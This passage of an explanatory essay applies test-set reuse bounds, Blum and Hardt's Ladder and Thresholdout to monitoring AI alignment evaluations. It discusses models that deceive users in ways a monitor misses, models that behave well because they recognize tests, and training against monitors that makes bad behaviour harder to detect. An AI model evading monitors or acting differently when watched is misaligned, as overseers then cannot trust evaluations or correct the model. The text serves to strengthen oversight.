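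ε = √((n ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2N)).

The table applies this reasoning to 1,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, so each margin holds with at least 95% probability.

| Use of the test | Models the bound must cover | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One model, tested once | 1 | 4.3 |
| After 10 pass/fail results | 1,024 | 7.3 |
| Up to 100 models, stopping at the first pass | 100 | 6.4 |
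| After 100 pass/fail results, at most three of them passes | About 167,000 | 8.9 |
| After 100 pass/fail results | 2^100 | 19 |
| After ten 32-bit scores | 2^320 | 34 |

Ten detailed scores can therefore weaken a test more than 100 verdicts can. The last row assumes that the monitor gives each case a fine-grained score and the developer sees the exact average. If the developer instead sees how many of the 1,000 cases the monitor flagged, there are 1,001 possible results. Ten such counts carry about 100 bits, so the margin is 19 points, the same as for 100 verdicts.

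Discarding failures does especially well by this measure. If a developer learns only that a model failed, and stops at the first pass, the only possible history before each new model is an unbroken run of failures, so the bound covers 100 models instead of 2^100. SparseValidate, a procedure from Dwork and colleagues, uses the same principle. It answers yes/no questions about the test data but stops after a set number of "yes" answers, and its answers reveal little if "yes" is rare.

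A larger test also helps, but the number of cases needed rises quickly. To keep the margin at 7.3 points after 100 ordinary verdicts, the developer would need almost 6,900 cases.

### How random guesses can climb a leaderboard

These margins are worst cases, but a simple attack shows that the danger is real. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies machine learning competitions in which a public leaderboard shows how well each team's predictions match a set of hidden labels. In the paper's attack, a team submits many lists of random yes/no guesses and keeps those that score at least 50%. It then submits a final list that gives, for each label, the most common answer among the lists it kept.

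Each list the team keeps agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 random lists, the final score would be about 61% by a rough calculation, although the method's accuracy on any other labels is still 50%. The attack uses only one bit from each submission, so showing pass/fail verdicts instead of scores would not stop it.

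For 1,000 bits and 4,000 labels, the formula above allows an error of 30 points, nearly three times what the attack achieves. But both the allowed error and the attack's error grow with the square root of the number of submissions. An AI developer who combined training settings according to which runs had passed could unintentionally produce the same kind of illusion.

### The Ladder

Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, relied mainly on limiting resubmissions and, to a lesser extent, on rounding scores. Companies also round scores to defend against outside attackers. Blum and Hardt proposed a different rule, the Ladder, which compares each submission's score with the team's best so far. If the new score is better by more than a fixed step η, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score, and the team learns only that the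 submission did not improve on it by more than η.

Scores run from 0 to 1, so with a step of η there can be only about 1/η improvements. A list of the submissions that brought an improvement, with their new scores, describes the whole history. With a step of 5 percentage points and 1,000 submissions, this list takes at most about 360 bits, whereas 1,000 ordinary verdicts can carry 1,000 bits.

With a suitable step, the error in the best score after k submissions is, with high probability, at most on the order of

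(log(kn)/n)^(1/3),

where n is the number of hidden labels. For a leaderboard that shows every score, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n). Under the Ladder, extra submissions therefore do little harm, but halving the guaranteed error takes roughly eight times as many labels. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k/n), even if nobody adapts to the results.

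In experiments, a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size from the statistical uncertainty in each comparison showed only a small bias under the attack. Replaying 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition through the Ladder barely changed the rankings. That competition had seen little overfitting, so the replay mainly shows that the Ladder doesn't harm honest teams.

The guarantee depends on each team having one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of labels needed to keep the error within ε grows in proportion to M/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors, where M is the number of accounts. Research groups in one company that share their results from a common test are similar to one team with several accounts.

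The Ladder suits a developer who wants to know whether the latest training method is the best so far. It is less useful for deciding whether to release a particular model, because it guarantees only that the best score is accurate, and a model that doesn't beat that score gets no score of its own.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed their main method, Thresholdout, for people who need to check many separate findings. It uses two sets of data: a training set, which the analyst can examine freely, and a holdout set, which only the algorithm can read. The analyst asks for the average of some quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the algorithm takes these steps:

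1. It computes the average on both sets.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the sets agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With high probability, every answer before that point is within a chosen tolerance of the true average. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as most findings hold up. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad findings can grow only with the square of the set's size.

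Dwork and colleagues tested this on examples with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst had 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 as a holdout. The analyst kept features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined the strongest 500 of them. The classifier appeared over 63% accurate on the holdout set because the analyst had already used that set to choose the features. With Thresholdout, it no longer appeared better than chance. In a second experiment, 20 of the features contained real information about the label, and the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout. Both experiments ran Thresholdout with less noise and a lower threshold than the proof requires, so the formal guarantee does not cover them.

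An AI developer could adapt this method by dividing test scenarios into an open set and a secret one. Researchers would study the open scenarios in as much detail as they liked, but would learn from the secret ones only whether a model behaves about equally well on both sets. If the monitor flagged a model in 2% of open scenarios and 9% of secret ones, the developer would know that training had fitted the open scenarios too closely.

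### Why heavily used benchmarks have held up

Researchers have reused some test sets for years with little harm. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. Classifiers scored lower on the new images, apparently because these were slightly harder. Each percentage point gained on the old images corresponded to more than one point on the new ones, whereas overfitting would have made later gains on the new images shrink.

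*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes part of this to similarity between models. If a new classifier makes mostly the same predictions as earlier ones, testing it adds little risk that a model will score well by luck. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who check only whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect following the Ladder.

These results are reassuring about people who improve models by hand, but they are less informative about an automated search that tries thousands of settings and picks the one with the lowest monitor score.

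### Errors that more test cases cannot remove

All of these guarantees concern sampling error, not whether the monitor is right. They measure how closely a monitor's result on the test cases matches the result it would give on every situation of the same kind.

Suppose a model deceives users in 30% of situations, but the monitor detects only one kind of deception and flags 10%. With 1,000 cases, the developer can be confident that the flag rate is within about 4 points of 10%. With a million cases, the margin is 0.14 points, but the result is still 20 points below the true rate of deception. The Ladder and Thresholdout wouldn't correct this error, because both would accurately estimate the 10% flag rate.

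Choosing between models can make such an error worse, even when the choice uses little information. If a developer trains eight models and keeps the one with the fewest flags, the choice uses only three bits of information, and the sampling margin for 1,000 cases rises from 4.3 to 5.4 percentage points. But the chosen model may be the one whose deceptions are all of the kind the monitor misses.

Discarding models partly limits this danger, because the developer can only select evasive models that training would have produced anyway. If one in 1,000 independent training runs produces a model that evades the test, the chance that ten runs include such a model is at most 1%. Training against the monitor, however, can make evasion common even if it was rare at first.

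Models that recognize tests cause another error of this kind. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but showed more signs of being aware that it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar scores as a sign of losing ground. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, adding more cases it can recognize will only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

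### Which monitors to hold back

To find systematic errors in one source of evidence, a developer needs a second source with different errors. In MacDermott's example, a second test with the same accuracy and independent errors would pass 81 of the 90 remaining aligned models and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, so 90% of the models that pass both tests would be aligned. If the second test always agreed with the first, the share would stay at 50%.

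The same reasoning applies when a developer trains against some monitors and keeps others for evaluation. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that monitors are much more useful for evaluation if developers don't train on them, but that much depends on whether the training monitors and the held-out ones tend to miss the same behavior. It quotes the researcher Bronson Schoen, who considers a held-out detector essential. Without one, a developer who trains against a model's internal activations and then sees no bad behavior can't tell whether the behavior has stopped or has only become harder to detect. Schoen also worries that companies will use such methods without a reliable held-out detector if the methods seem to solve reward hacking.

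Neel Nanda, who worked with Wong on the programming experiments, replies that "model internals" covers many techniques, and training against one may leave others intact. Nanda would be more concerned if developers kept retraining a probe during the run, for instance every 100 steps, because the model might then lose any representation that a probe could easily read. If the probe stays frozen during the run, the developer can probably train a new probe afterward and use it for evaluation.

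The fresh probes that Fel and colleagues trained after their arithmetic runs give this some support. Wong and colleagues' replacement judges did less well, probably because the same disguise can mislead different judges that read the same text.

A developer could measure this overlap by training a model against one monitor and then checking how much worse the others become at detecting the remaining bad behavior. Evidence from outside the test set can also help. Besides fixed evaluations, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment, as well as adversarial auditing. A model that recognizes artificial tests may still misbehave in real use, where deployment monitoring might catch it if the monitor can recognize the behavior.
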